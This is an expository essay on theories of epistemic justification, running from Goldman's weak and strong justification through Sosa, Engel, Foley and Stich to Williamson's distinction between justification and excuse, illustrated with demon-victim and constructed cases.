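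The third entry invites a more ingenious objection. A method could take all of Vicki's beliefs as premises and always conclude "My perceptual processes are unreliable". The conclusion is true, so the method has a perfect record, and Vicki seems to have a reliable way of telling after all. Goldman doubted that a procedure with only one possible output is a method. He also denied that it was available to her, because her existing processes and methods, applied to her beliefs and experiences, give her no natural way of arriving at it, and everything she knows leads away from it.

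### How available is "available"?

This answer suggests that something is available to a person if she could reach it from where she is, using what she already has. This test clearly rules out the one-conclusion method, but how it applies to astrology is less clear. A man who can count and remember could think of keeping a tally. He might even think of asking an astrologer to vouch for a reading before the battle, so that nobody could find fault with it afterwards, but it is hard to say how large a step that would be for him.

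Goldman accepted that his terms were vague. He used the question of what evidence a person possesses as his model. A strict view counts only the evidence she is consciously thinking about, a generous view counts everything stored in her memory, and a middle view counts what she is thinking about and what she could easily recall. Suppose the physician read a damning parish register ten years ago and has not thought of it since. She possesses that evidence on the generous view but not on the strict one. On the middle view, it depends on how much prompting she would need.

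Availability is vaguer still, because it covers the believer's social world as well as her memory. A register in the church across the street is clearly available to the physician. One in a private library three days' ride away might be available to a scholar with a free month but not to a physician with forty patients. Whether evidence counts as available depends largely on how hard it is to get, and people apply different standards on different occasions. Goldman therefore conceded that weak justification is vague, but he thought that on any normal understanding of "available", his astrology believer had no available way to discover that the method was unreliable.

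In 1979 he had dealt with a similar difficulty by concentrating on the evidence a person already has and what it implies. The later treatment allows more to count. It also seems better suited to its subject, since blame varies with how easily someone could have done better. Most people would blame the physician a great deal for ignoring the register across the street, somewhat for ignoring one in the next town, and not at all for failing to ride for three days. A sharp definition of availability would draw a line somewhere in that series, and the line would be hard to defend. Without one, though, the theory doesn't settle many of the historical cases that people argue about.

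### Reliability in the believer's own world

Weak justification accounted for Vicki's case, so Goldman no longer needed a standard of reliability that stayed the same in every possible world. He now allowed a system of rules to be right in one world and wrong in another. People who sense clairvoyance waves can therefore have strongly justified beliefs, even though clairvoyance would fail in our world. Rabinowitz welcomes this change. On the new view, strong justification always requires reliability, but the reliability of any process, even sight, depends on the world.

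The change also removed one of Goldman's reasons for having rules. In 1986 he had favoured them partly because calling a belief justified suggests that the believer has a right to it, which the language of permission captures well. As Mattey observes, weak justification could now capture this idea of a right, though Goldman had other reasons for rules that still applied.

One of the three remaining technical problems was that a rule people seldom follow can have a perfect record by chance, so Goldman also counted results in worlds close to the believer's own. A person who tosses a coin to decide whether a stranger is married may be right, but in many close worlds the coin lands the other way and the person is wrong.

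Another problem is that rules permit beliefs without requiring them, so people can follow the same system in very different ways. Suppose a system permits beliefs based on sight, which are true 97% of the time, and beliefs about other people's motives, which are true 70% of the time. If someone forms nine beliefs by sight for every one about motives, about 94% of their beliefs will be true. For someone with the opposite habits, the figure is about 73%. With a threshold of 90%, the system passes for the first person but not the second. Goldman suggested requiring a tolerably high score for every such pattern of use, or for an average pattern.

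The last problem is that the 1986 theory could count guessing as justified if it belonged to the same system as vision, because vision's reliability would make up for guessing's unreliability. Goldman called this the epistemic free rider problem and solved it by requiring that no part of the system have too low a proportion of true beliefs. If each rule must pass on its own, any mixture of the rules will pass too, at least when the rules don't supply premises to one another. So this requirement would also largely solve the problem about patterns of use. However, it makes the theory open again to Alston's objection that judgements about motives should not have to be as reliable as eyesight.

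### Luck

If strong justification depends on which world a person lives in, it depends partly on luck. The woman in the park has strongly justified beliefs through no merit of her own, while Vicki, her mental double, does not. That may seem unfair in a theory of which methods are proper.

Goldman accepted that justification can depend on luck and argued that this was harmless. Knowledge already involves luck, since a justified belief may turn out to be false, or may be true only by accident, as in Gettier's cases. He asked why luck in justification should be shocking if there is luck in knowledge. His critics could reply that those are accidents of fact, while justification is an evaluation, and evaluations should not depend on accidents.

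To answer this reply, he described two equally reckless truck drivers. One hits a child, and the other avoids doing so only because no child happens to be in the road. People hold the driver who hit the child more accountable. Similarly, people call someone a good artist partly because of talent or training, and both may be a matter of luck.

The artist is a better example than the truck drivers. Calling a belief well formed needn't imply that the believer deserved to live in a friendly world, just as praising a painter's work doesn't imply that she deserved her talent. The truck drivers are more awkward for Goldman because many people, on reflection, think the two equally blameworthy and say the difference lies in what each has to answer for. And if the drivers do show, as he intended, that luck affects how much blame a person deserves, they cause trouble for another of his claims. He went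 on to say that people who want justification to be free of luck can find that in weak justification, but weak justification is a matter of blame.

Weak justification also depends on luck in a plainer way. For the physician, it is luck whether the church across the street has a parish register, and that may decide whether she had a reliable way of telling that her powder fails. But a believer does not lose weak justification through bad luck that nobody in their position could have detected, which was the kind that made reliabilism seem harsh to Vicki.

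### A concession to internalism?

Goldman seemed to be compromising with internalists by counting blameless error as weakly justified. He said he had no objection to combining the two views, but found it hard to tell whether he was doing so because philosophers disagreed about what "internalism" meant. He doubted that weak justification would satisfy internalists, since most of them wanted something more demanding. Its third condition also isn't internalist in the usual sense, because a person may be unable to tell by reflection whether a way of discovering that her method is unreliable is available to her.

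He was right that internalists would not be content. According to the textbook chapter *Rule Reliabilism and The Evil-Demon Problem*, they could deny that there is anything weak about the justification of a demon's victim. Her evidence supports her perceptual beliefs, so on their view those beliefs are completely justified, and the unreliability of her perception takes nothing away. Goldman's four conditions are all negative and say nothing of the support her experiences give her. (Sosa objected, moreover, that they are too easy to meet even as an account of blamelessness.)

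Rabinowitz, by contrast, argues that Goldman should have kept strong justification and dropped the weak kind, because weak justification can't turn a true belief into knowledge, and because reliability and blamelessness are too different to both capture the concept of justification. He thinks people who call the astrology believer justified have absorbed the bias of a long internalist tradition.

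The argument about two tests works only if there is a single concept to capture, which Goldman denied. The appeal to bias is also risky, since anyone can make it against an intuition they want to ignore. But the point about knowledge is good. Goldman himself used the believer's lack of knowledge as evidence that the belief was unjustified, and weak justification does not supply what the belief lacks to count as knowledge.

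### Blameless believers and the best available standards

Weak justification differs from following the best available standards, although the physician seems to have both. Goldman's conditions concern whether the believer could have discovered that his method is bad, not whether a better one was available. In Goldman's own example, the believer predicts battles from the zodiac. Even in a culture without statistics, anyone could count the soldiers on each side, which probably predicts battles better. The believer may well have had a better method available, but he had no way of knowing that it was better.

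Two constructed cases, neither of them Goldman's, separate the ideas more cleanly.

In the first, a village doctor treats five fevers that begin with the same symptoms. The best sign of which fever a patient has is the colour of the rash. She has followed 100 patients until it was clear which fever each had, and the rash had indicated the right one in only 40 of them, so she knows that it is wrong 60% of the time. No other known sign is right more than 25% of the time. Today's patient has a dark rash, which indicates marsh fever, and she believes that he has it.

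The doctor uses the best sign there is, but she fails Goldman's second condition because she knows that the sign is unreliable. She also fails the third because she can tell this from her own record. This doesn't prove that she is to blame, since Goldman offered the four conditions as jointly sufficient for weak justification, not as a complete definition. But it is hard to see what could excuse her for believing something she herself considers more likely to be false than true. If she has to choose a treatment, she can reasonably treat the patient for marsh fever because it is the most likely of the five, without believing that he has it.

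Someone might object that, by the best available standards, she should suspend judgement. If truth and error have equal weight, a belief based on the rash has an expected score of −0.2 (0.4 − 0.6), which is worse than the 0 for suspending judgement. The objection is fair if "standards" includes rules about when to believe anything at all. The case then shows only that using the best method of answering a question isn't enough, because sometimes one shouldn't answer it.

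The other case concerns a commander in a culture like the one Goldman imagined. The enemy will come through one of four mountain passes, and her culture approves of two ways to find out which, reading the stars and consulting an oracle. The stars give the right answer 28 times in 100 and the oracle 35 times, compared with 25 for guessing. Each method has its own experts, who explain away its failures. Custom forbids putting the same question to both, so nobody has ever compared them. The commander consults the stars and believes what they indicate.

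She meets all four conditions, so her belief is weakly justified, but she used the worse of two methods open to her. A defender of best standards could reply that the best available method means the best one she could identify, and that she could not have identified either. On that reading, she did nothing wrong by the best-standards view. This brings the view closer to blamelessness, but the two still differ, because the feverish physician who misread her textbook was blameless without following any standards.

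In the table below, "the best available method" means the best method the believer could have used, whether or not the believer could identify it as the best.

| Believer | Reliable? | Best available? | Blameless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who adds a column in two ways | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Horse buyer | Yes | Probably, though he can't state it | Yes, if he has had no warning |
| Jones, who ignores his parents' story | Yes | No | No |
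| Eighteenth-century physician | No | Yes | Yes |
| Astrology believer | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Vicki | No | Yes | Yes |
| Village doctor (constructed here) | No | Yes, among ways of naming the fever | No |
| Commander (constructed here) | No | No | Yes |

The physician and the village doctor both use the best method they have, and the doctor's is twice as reliable, since her rash is right four times in ten and the physician's powder works two times in ten. Yet the physician is blameless and the doctor isn't, because only the doctor kept a record. She loses her justification only by continuing to believe the rash after learning how often it misleads, so the result is less perverse than it seems. If she suspended judgement, she would be blameless too, and she would still know more about fevers than the physician does.

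## Too weak a status, and stronger accounts of good standards (1987 to 1999)

Goldman intended his four conditions for weak justification to pick out blameless believers. Sosa objected that a person can meet them while thinking very badly of her own belief. The conditions concern her opinion of the process or method that actually produced the belief, and she may be wrong about which one did.

Suppose a farmer believes that the coming winter will be hard. She thinks the idea came to her in a dream, and she regards dreams as worthless for forecasting. She actually read it in an almanac months ago and has forgotten doing so. The almanac is equally worthless, but she and everyone she knows trust it, and she has no way of finding out how bad it is. No source she trusts would turn her against almanacs either, so she meets all four conditions. Yet it would be strange to call her blameless for continuing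 to hold a belief that she herself attributes to a worthless source.

Sosa repaired the definition by making it about the belief instead of the process. On his version, the believer must not think that the belief is ill-formed, and must have no available way to determine that it is. The farmer does think the belief is ill-formed, and so no longer meets the definition. This answers the objection, and a reliabilist can accept it without conceding anything, since an ill-formed belief is still one that an unreliable process produced.

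Strong justification seems to need the same repair. If the almanac had been excellent, the farmer would have used a reliable method and had no doubts about it. Her belief would then meet Goldman's conditions for strong justification, read literally, even though she thought she had dreamt it.

### What Vicki shares with other people

Weak justification has another drawback as an account of Vicki. People who defend her usually say that her beliefs are as good as the beliefs of the woman in the park. But only badly formed beliefs can be weakly justified, so the two women can't share this status. Sosa therefore dropped the restriction. He called a belief, well formed or not, meta-justified if the believer doesn't think it badly formed and has no available way of determining that it is. Both women's beliefs are meta-justified.

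Sosa thought that even this left out most of what is good about Vicki's beliefs. He imagined a man whose beliefs come from demons throwing dice. By coincidence, the dice give him exactly the beliefs of a normal person, including a detailed and coherent story about why his faculties are trustworthy. But his beliefs don't match his experiences. He believes that he has a splitting headache when he feels no pain, and that there is a black cube of coal in front of him when he seems to see a round white snowball.

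This man does not think his beliefs are ill-formed, and he can't find out that they are, because any conclusion he reached about them would also come from the dice. So he is meta-justified, but something is wrong with him that isn't wrong with Vicki, who at least believes in trees when she seems to see trees.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone's beliefs could diverge so far from their experiences. Sosa offered them a version in which the demon damages the victim's nerves, so that signals pass through a randomising gate before they lead to any belief. He also described a victim with no demon at work inside him, whose new beliefs arise at random from among the many that his experiences and other beliefs allow.

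Sosa invented "superweak" justification to show how easy it is to find something favourable to say about a demon's victim. A belief is superweakly justified if an unreliable process produced it but the believer did not acquire it through a deliberate policy of believing falsehoods. Vicki's beliefs pass this test, but nobody would say that this is why they seem justified.

### Virtue relative to an environment

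Sosa's own explanation starts from intellectual virtue, by which he meant an ability rather than a trait of character such as honesty. A person has an intellectual virtue if she is disposed to be right about a certain field of questions, under certain conditions, in a certain environment. For ordinary sight, the field might be the shapes and colours of objects, the conditions might be good light and a distance of about an arm's length, and the environment might be the surface of the earth.

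This disposition depends on the person's inner nature, and she keeps it when she leaves the environment, just as a ball on a level floor is still disposed to roll down a slope. Vicki is right about almost nothing in her vat, but she would be right about the trees if she were put in the park with her mind working as it does now. Her perception is therefore a virtue relative to our environment but not to hers. Sosa concluded that her beliefs are justified relative to our environment and unjustified relative to the vat, and that she has no knowledge. The man with the dice would do no better in the park, because his beliefs would still come from the dice.

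Almost everyone is disposed to be right about something somewhere, so Sosa added a comparison with other people. A believer must not be grossly worse at being right than the relevant group, normally humanity as a whole. She is grossly worse if she is rarely right, or is right only about a very narrow range of questions, only in a very restricted environment, or only under unusual conditions.

Goldman classed both Vicki and the astrology believer as weakly justified, but many people feel that she is doing better than he is. Sosa's theory can explain why. Her way of forming beliefs works in a normal human environment, while using the zodiac to predict battles works neither in our world nor in the believer's own. The eighteenth-century physician's trust in her textbook is no better than the astrology believer's trust in the zodiac, since the powder fails both in our world and in hers.

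The difficulty is choosing the environment. There could be a world where battles can be predicted from the stars, and relative to that world the astrology believer has a virtue. Sosa answered that we take the normal human environment for granted unless something suggests otherwise. That gives the usual verdict on Vicki. For people who sense clairvoyance waves, we have to switch to their environment, and the theory needs a reason to switch for them but not for her.

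Sosa then distinguished apt beliefs from justified ones. A belief is *apt* relative to an environment if it comes from something that counts as an intellectual virtue in that environment. It is *justified*, in a narrower sense than usual, if it coheres with the believer's other beliefs, including her beliefs about which ways of forming beliefs to trust. An infant who senses that food is nearby may have an apt belief without any view about whether to trust the way she formed it. Sosa called this animal knowledge, and reserved the name reflective knowledge for beliefs that are both apt and justified. A clairvoyant like Norman could have at best animal knowledge.

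On these definitions, the physician's belief is justified but not apt. It fits well with everything she has read about fevers and about the authority of her textbook. But Sosa thought that coherence deserves respect only where it helps people reach the truth, so this is not a clear victory for the best-standards view. In a demon's world, someone who works to make her beliefs more coherent and comprehensive only builds a more elaborate set of falsehoods. The physician's environment is less hostile, and coherent thinking serves her well on most subjects. One can therefore admire the way she thinks without admiring her belief about the powder.

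### A justified person and a justified belief

Mylan Engel offered a simpler diagnosis. Philosophers usually treat "she is justified in believing that it will rain" and "her belief that it will rain is justified" as two ways of putting the same thing. Engel (1988), in *Personal and doxastic variants of epistemic justification*, argued that they make different claims, because one evaluates a person and the other evaluates a belief. He called the two kinds of justification personal and doxastic. (This is not the usual contrast between doxastic and propositional justification.)

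Engel had been an assistant at a summer institute that Lehrer and Goldman directed in 1986, and his theory combines something from each. He gave a reliabilist account of doxastic justification and an internalist account of personal justification, on which a person's justification depends on how her beliefs cohere. On this view, Vicki is justified in believing that there is a tree in front of her, but the belief itself is not justified. Both sides of the disagreement about her can therefore be right, because they have been answering different questions.

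Engel supported this with an analogy from ethics, where it is common to judge people and their actions separately. A careful nurse may give a patient the wrong drug because someone at the factory switched the labels. She has done the wrong thing, but that doesn't make her a worse nurse.

Unlike Goldman's weak justification, personal justification does not require anything to have gone wrong. The woman in the park has both of Engel's kinds of justification and Vicki has one of them, so Engel can explain what they share without Sosa's extra definition. On Engel's account, ordinary knowledge requires a justified belief but not a justified person, although facts about the person can undermine it. A more intellectual kind of knowledge requires both.

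Engel thought that the whole dispute between internalists and externalists came from overlooking this distinction. As evidence, he pointed to how differently philosophers describe the concept they are supposed to be analysing. Chisholm, for instance, saw no direct relation between justification and truth, while Cohen thought a connection with truth was part of the concept. Engel inferred that they could not all have the same concept in mind. He may be right, but people also disagree deeply about what justice requires without meaning different things by "justice".

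Internalists such as Feldman and Conee would not accept the settlement anyway, because they count Vicki's belief as justified, not only Vicki herself. Sosa's man with the dice is also a problem for any account of personal justification that depends only on coherence among beliefs, because his beliefs cohere perfectly and he still seems to be doing badly.

### A person's own deepest standards

So far, people have said in Vicki's favour that she isn't to blame, that her faculties would work elsewhere, or that her beliefs fit together. Richard Foley's *The Theory of Epistemic Rationality* (1987) defended a different kind of answer, which depends on whether a belief would satisfy the person's own deepest standards. On this view, a belief is rational for someone if, after ideal reflection, she would regard holding it as a good way to have accurate beliefs now.

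Foley treated this as one case of a general account of rationality. An action is rational if the person would, on reflection, think it an effective way of reaching her goals, and a belief is rational if it meets the same test for a purely intellectual goal. He agreed with reliabilists that a person's evidence about the reliability of her methods matters. But that evidence can mislead her, like evidence about anything else, so he denied that her methods must be reliable for her beliefs to be rational. Vicki's beliefs easily count as rational, since no amount of reflection would lead her to reject them.

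The theory's results are harder to accept when people sincerely follow a bad oracle. Two merchants, for example, might ask the same oracle whether their ships will return before winter. The oracle answers yes or no and is right half the time. Each merchant can remember 20 answers, 10 of them wrong, but neither has counted the errors.

The first merchant believes that nobody should rely on a witness who is wrong half the time. He applies this to sailors and servants but has never thought to apply it to the oracle. If he reflected, he would see that the oracle fails by his own standard. His belief that the ship will return is therefore irrational on Foley's theory, however sincere he is.

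The second merchant's deepest conviction is that a god speaks through the oracle and cannot be wrong. When a prediction seems to fail, he concludes that somebody misheard it. Reflection makes him surer of this, because the failures are what he would expect from careless listeners. On Foley's theory, his belief is rational. It is harder to say whether it is weakly justified because, as with the astrology believer, it is doubtful that a tally of failures is available to him.

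It seems perverse that the more dogmatic merchant gets the better verdict. A defender of Foley can reply that the theory measures only how well a belief fits the believer's own point of view. The first merchant does worse on that measure because he violates a standard he accepts. We can still say that the second merchant is badly mistaken and ought to have been brought up differently. The reply is reasonable as long as calling a belief "rational" doesn't suggest that it is likely to be true.

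Passing Foley's test also differs from following the best available standards. Suppose a clerk at the harbour keeps records of every voyage and predicts returns correctly 80% of the time. If anyone may consult him, his records are plausibly the best source available to both merchants. The second merchant would reject them on reflection whenever they conflicted with the oracle, so his belief can be rational in Foley's sense without meeting the best available standards.

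Even the first merchant isn't irrational merely because he hasn't visited the clerk. The goal is to have accurate beliefs now, and a visit would improve only his later beliefs. Foley therefore doesn't have to decide which books or experts are within a person's reach, but he has to say what the person would think after ideal reflection, which nobody knows for most people on most subjects.

### The evaluator's list

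Goldman returned to the demon and clairvoyant cases in "Epistemic Folkways and Scientific Epistemology" (1992), this time focusing on the people who judge them. He used "epistemic folkways" to mean the ordinary concepts and habits people use to evaluate beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the resulting theory two-stage, or approved-list, reliabilism.

In the first stage, people form opinions about which ways of forming beliefs are reliable, based on what they observe and infer about how these have performed in the actual world. They end up with mental lists of approved processes, such as seeing and remembering, and disapproved ones, such as guessing and wishful thinking. In the second stage, they judge a particular belief by comparing its source with the lists. They call the belief justified if its source is on the approved list or strongly resembles something on it, and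 unjustified if its source matches the disapproved list.

Vicki uses perception, which is on the approved list, so people call her beliefs justified. Norman's power sounds like extrasensory perception, which is on many people's disapproved list, so they call his belief unjustified. In both cases people go by their lists, even though they know from the story how reliable the process is.

That last feature is odd if the purpose of evaluating beliefs is to get at the truth. Dogramaci calls such cases stark exceptions, because we criticise someone who we know tracks the truth very well and praise someone who we know tracks it very badly. Goldman's theory explains them by habit. Once a person has stored a verdict on a process, she does not work it out again for each new case, and imaginary cases give her no practical reason to do so.

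The power to sense clairvoyance waves resembles extrasensory perception, which would make the resulting beliefs unjustified, but it also resembles sight, which would make them justified. If evaluators notice the resemblance to sight, the theory gives the common verdict on all three cases, which no earlier version did. But the theory would have been equally compatible with the opposite verdict, so getting these cases right is not strong evidence for it. Goldman took the idea of matching from a psychological theory on which people classify things by comparing them with remembered examples, and *Indicator Reliabilism* argues that the analogy doesn't support his theory of justification.

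On this theory, a modern reader has oracles on her disapproved list and will call both merchants' beliefs unjustified. A neighbour who grew up trusting the oracle has it on his approved list and will call both justified. Foley has a reason to distinguish the two merchants, but neither evaluator does, because both merchants formed their beliefs by asking the same oracle.

The theory explains what the two evaluators say, but it can be combined with different accounts of which of them is right. On a contextualist account, "justified" refers to the speaker's own list, so the neighbour speaks truly when he calls the beliefs justified, and the reader speaks truly when she denies it. They only appear to disagree. On an assessor-relativist account, the truth of the neighbour's statement depends on the list of whoever is assessing it. The reader can correctly call his statement false, and he can correctly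 say the same of her denial. This preserves the disagreement but favours neither of them.

Goldman also wanted to improve on the folkways. This was a separate project, the "scientific epistemology" in his title, and it would partly use psychology to find out which processes lead to truth. Someone doing this could count the oracle's successes and tell the neighbour to change his list. The actual record therefore still matters for correcting our standards, but it no longer directly explains ordinary verdicts. Rabinowitz, who discusses the 1992 theory as a form of virtue reliabilism, prefers Goldman's earlier work.

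### Stich and the gambler

If evaluators in different cultures keep different lists, reflection might bring the lists together through a procedure Nelson Goodman had described. We give up a rule of inference if it leads to an inference we refuse to accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. Goodman thought that the resulting agreement between rules and inferences, which John Rawls later named reflective equilibrium, was all the justification either needs.

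Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, argued that this procedure can endorse terrible rules. His main example, from earlier work with Richard Nisbett, was the gambler's fallacy. A gambler throwing two dice believes that a seven becomes more likely each time he fails to throw one. The chance is one in six on every throw, even after 10 failures. He may be misled because the chance of at least one seven in 11 throws is about 87%.

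Stich thought that many people reason like this gambler, and that they accept the rule when someone states it and gives them time to think. Henry Coppée taught it in an 1874 logic textbook. If Goodman was right, these people are justified in their inferences about dice, a conclusion few philosophers would accept.

Stich acknowledged that whether the fallacy would survive careful reflection is an empirical question, but he argued that the possibility was enough for his objection. If justification *consists* in reflective equilibrium, then a rule that someone could bring into equilibrium would be justified for that person, however foolish the rule was.

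Defenders of Goodman could also require the rules to fit a person's philosophical and psychological views. Stich replied that many people have outlandish philosophical views, and that fitting the rules to them might make the rules worse. The second merchant's theology has this effect. Stich and Nisbett had once favoured counting only the equilibrium reached by experts. But people choose their own experts, and Stich took from Conee and Feldman the example of a group that follows a charismatic and completely mad guru. On the expert proposal, the guru's rules would be justified for everyone in the group. The same would be true of a town that regarded the oracle's priests as its experts.

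Reliabilists can reply to these examples that the gambler's rule gives him false beliefs about his chances, and that reflective approval does not change this. But Stich pointed out in *Epistemic relativism* that reliabilism does not select a single set of rules for everyone either. He imagined two victims of a demon, one who reasons as we do and one whose reasoning is quite mad. Since the demon supplies radically misleading evidence, the mad reasoner may reach more true beliefs than the sane one. The best way to form beliefs may also depend on whether a society has writing, mathematics or organised science.

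Stich did not regard this as a defect. A theory can be very demanding even if the best rules vary with circumstances, because it will usually rank one set of rules above another in any particular circumstances. In the merchants' town, checking the harbour records is better than asking the oracle, whatever might be true in a town without records.

Stich also challenged, more generally, the way Goldman defended reliabilism. In 1986 Goldman had argued that his criterion fits the ordinary concept of justification. Stich replied that people inherit that concept from their culture, just as they inherit ways of reasoning, so counting as justified under it gives them no reason to think that their reasoning is better than anyone else's. He cited Hallen and Sodipo's study of the Yoruba in West Africa, which found that the main distinction the Yoruba draw is between what a person has witnessed and what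 she has inferred or heard from others. Most of what English speakers call scientific knowledge falls into the second, lower category.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Collected Papers, Volume 2* presents the challenge as a question of whose principles and whose concept of justification should count. A reliabilist can answer that the best methods for anyone who wants true beliefs are those that lead to truth, whatever any culture calls them. Stich accepted this but noted that the reason to prefer reliable methods then comes entirely from the desire for truth. A person who cares about truth has that reason even if Goldman was wrong about what "justified" means.

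This concession removes the need to show that ordinary speakers are reliabilists, and strong justification is still well worth having. Kornblith took a similar approach in *Epistemic Normativity*. He rejected Goldman's appeal to the meaning of epistemic terms and based the norms of belief on people's desires, but he argued against Stich that such norms can be universal. One reason is that nearly every desire gives a person some use for true beliefs. The merchants want to know whether to borrow against their cargo, and the gambler wants to know how much to bet.

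Foley's theory gives a different answer. A Foleyan can first question whether the gambler's rule would survive reflection as deep as the theory requires. Most gamblers also believe that dice have no memory, and with enough thought they might see that this belief conflicts with the rule. If so, the gambler resembles the first merchant, and his belief about the next throw is irrational by his own standards.

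A gambler might still keep the rule after that reflection, perhaps because he believes that luck is a force that owes him a seven. Foley's theory then counts his belief as rational. In 1988 Stich knew of nobody who had defended this sort of conclusion about Goodman's test in print, although he later described Foley's position as having some features of relativism. Foley could accept that the gambler's belief is rational more easily than a traditional epistemologist could, because he came to separate the theory of knowledge from the theory of rational belief. In his later work, to know something is to have a true belief and not lack important information about it. The gambler lacks the information that past throws don't affect the next one, so even when he correctly predicts a seven, he doesn't know that it is coming.

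## Justified or merely excused (2000 to 2026)

On Foley's theory, the merchant who cannot doubt the oracle has a rational belief about his ship, but on Timothy Williamson's theory he has at most an excuse. Williamson thinks that philosophers who call deceived believers justified have mistaken an excuse for a justification. If he is right, following the best available standards doesn't justify a belief and at best protects the believer from blame.

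Beddor explains the distinction with a driver whose speedometer has just stopped working. The speed limit is 60 miles an hour and the car is doing 61, but the speedometer shows 59 and the driver has no reason to suspect a fault. The driver has a good excuse, which might persuade a magistrate to waive the fine, but has still broken the speed limit.

In 1980, Goldman was inclined to say something similar about the pre-scientific man, though he later treated blamelessness as a kind of justification. Williamson also explains where excuses come from, so he can say more in Vicki's defense than that she is blameless.

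### Three norms

In "Justifications, Excuses, and Sceptical Scenarios", Williamson distinguishes a primary norm from two that derive from it. The secondary norm is to have a general disposition to comply with the primary norm. The tertiary norm is to do what someone with that disposition would do in the circumstances.

Suppose a woman promises to meet a friend at noon. The primary norm requires her to be there at noon, the secondary norm requires her to be someone who generally keeps promises, and the tertiary norm requires her to act as such a person would. She sets out early, but her train breaks down and she arrives at one. She has violated only the primary norm. A man who rarely keeps promises has agreed to come too, and he catches the same train because he wants to do some shopping first. He has violated both the primary and secondary norms, but he has met the tertiary norm because he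 did what a promise-keeper would have done.

Williamson's primary norm for belief is to believe only what one knows. A belief that complies with this norm is justified, and one that violates it but complies with the tertiary norm is excused. Suppose Vicki led an ordinary life until last night, when someone put her brain in a vat. This morning she seems to see a tree.

- She violates the primary norm, because there is no tree, so she can't know that there is one.
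- She complies with the secondary norm, because she still has the dispositions that gave her knowledge yesterday.
- She complies with the tertiary norm, because anyone with those dispositions would believe the same thing after the same experiences.

If she has always been in the vat, it is less clear that she is disposed to know anything about trees. But she believes what a person with that disposition would believe, so she still has an excuse.

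Process reliabilists can adopt this structure without accepting that only knowledge is justified. Their primary norm would be to form beliefs only by reliable processes, and Vicki would violate that too. The two versions differ about ordinary bad luck. Someone who consults an excellent almanac on the one day it is wrong has a justified belief according to the reliabilist, but only an excuse according to Williamson. On his view no false belief is justified, which is hard to accept for anyone who thought that Gettier's Smith was justified in believing that Jones would get the job.

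Williamson's conditions for an excuse are stricter than Goldman's for weak justification. Sosa's man with the dice believes he has a splitting headache when he feels no pain. Nobody with a disposition to know would believe that, so he violates the tertiary norm, although he has no way of finding out that his beliefs are badly formed. The eighteenth-century physician is a harder case. If any careful person of her day would have trusted the textbook, she has an excuse. But a careful person might have noticed that the textbook explained away every failure, and withheld her trust. The answer depends on how careful the imagined person is, which is about as vague as which methods were available.

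Williamson argues that the tertiary norm can't justify a belief, because some beliefs satisfy it and are plainly unjustified. Dykstra, in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, replies that these beliefs satisfy Williamson's rough statement of the norm but not a more careful one. In an invented example, a careful bookkeeper drops a digit at the end of a sixteen-hour day and believes the wrong total. Careful bookkeepers make such slips when they are exhausted, so in one sense she did what a careful person would do. But the slip doesn't express her carefulness. If the norm requires a belief that expresses carefulness, she has violated it and Vicki hasn't. Dykstra concludes that Williamson needs another reason to think that complying with the tertiary norm doesn't justify a belief.

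### Does Vicki need an excuse?

If Vicki should not believe that there is a tree in front of her, her alternatives are to believe that there is no tree or to suspend judgement. Beddor finds neither right, and takes this as some reason to think that she is believing as she should and is not merely blameless.

Williamson replies that Vicki ought to suspend judgement in the same sense that the driver with the broken speedometer ought to slow down, even though nothing inside the car suggests it. The reply is consistent, but it has an odd result. If Vicki does suspend judgement about the tree, for no reason, while seeming to see it in broad daylight, she complies with the primary norm, because she no longer believes anything about the tree that she doesn't know. Yet she seems to be thinking worse than before. Williamson can say that she now violates the tertiary norm, since a person disposed to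 know would have formed the belief, but he then has to rely on the lesser norm to explain what is wrong with her.

Madison's *On Justifications and Excuses* argues against answering the demon problem by appeal to excuses. Many familiar excuses fit Vicki badly. Duress excuses a clerk who signs a false record at gunpoint, but nobody is forcing Vicki to believe something against her better judgement. She is also thinking clearly, unlike the feverish physician who misread her textbook.

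Ignorance fits better, because Vicki doesn't know about the computer. But ignorance excuses people only when it is reasonable. The driver has an excuse because she trusted a speedometer that had always worked. She would have none if she believed the car was doing 59 because she had dreamt it. Her excuse for speeding therefore depends on the good standing of her belief about her speed. When a belief is what needs excusing, it is hard to see what the excuse could depend on except the good standing of that belief or others like it. Defenders of the excuse can call this standing "reasonableness" and deny that it amounts to justification. They would then agree with internalists that Vicki's belief has some merit, but disagree about whether that merit is enough to make the belief permissible.

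Mikkel Gerken complained in 2011 that the appeal to excuses is ad hoc. The worry is understandable, because a philosopher could defend almost any norm of belief by saying that people who seem to be justified in violating it are only excused. Boult (2017), in *Epistemic normativity and the justification-excuse distinction*, considers the complaint in light of later work by Williamson and Clayton Littlejohn. Williamson's three norms partly answer it, because they apply to promises as well as to beliefs. Jessica Brown has also criticised the view that only knowledge justifies, including its appeal to excuses. Littlejohn replies to her in *A justification for excuses*.

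Beddor also questions whether there is independent evidence that people confuse excuse with justification, as everyone who calls Vicki justified must be doing if she is merely excused. People can tell the difference in the case of the driver. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's point about permissibility helps Williamson, because it explains how someone could do wrong without being able to tell, but it doesn't show that Vicki has done wrong.

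Williamson's view also has trouble accounting for degrees of justification. In *The Composite Nature of Epistemic Justification*, Paul Silva points out that justification comes in degrees but permission does not. Armed robbery is worse than petty theft, but it isn't more forbidden. Someone who sees and hears Alvin in the next room, however, has more justification for believing that he is in the building than someone who only hears him. If justification were just compliance with a norm, both would have it equally. Silva concludes that justification is a composite of several kinds of normative status.

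### Radha and Nour

Cases in which a demon or computer deceives someone make it easy to judge the victim's beliefs justified. Srinivasan's *Radical Externalism* (2020) uses cases of bad ideology, which suggest the opposite verdict. In one, Radha's husband beats her. She believes she deserves it, and everyone she knows agrees. Her belief fits everything other people have told her, so internalists seem committed to calling it justified. Srinivasan thinks it is not, because it has no suitable connection with the truth.

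In another case, Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at the home of a white friend from university. Her friend's father is welcoming, pours plenty of wine and asks her about herself. She leaves convinced that he is racist against Arabs, but she can't work out which of his actions gave her that idea. She has responded to real signs of racism, and Srinivasan counts her belief as justified.

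Radha's position is much like Vicki's, and Nour's is much like Norman's. Yet people who call Vicki justified and Norman unjustified tend to call Radha unjustified and Nour justified. In *Radical Externalism*, Srinivasan presents this as a serious worry for internalists, because the paired cases are alike in every respect that should matter to internalists.

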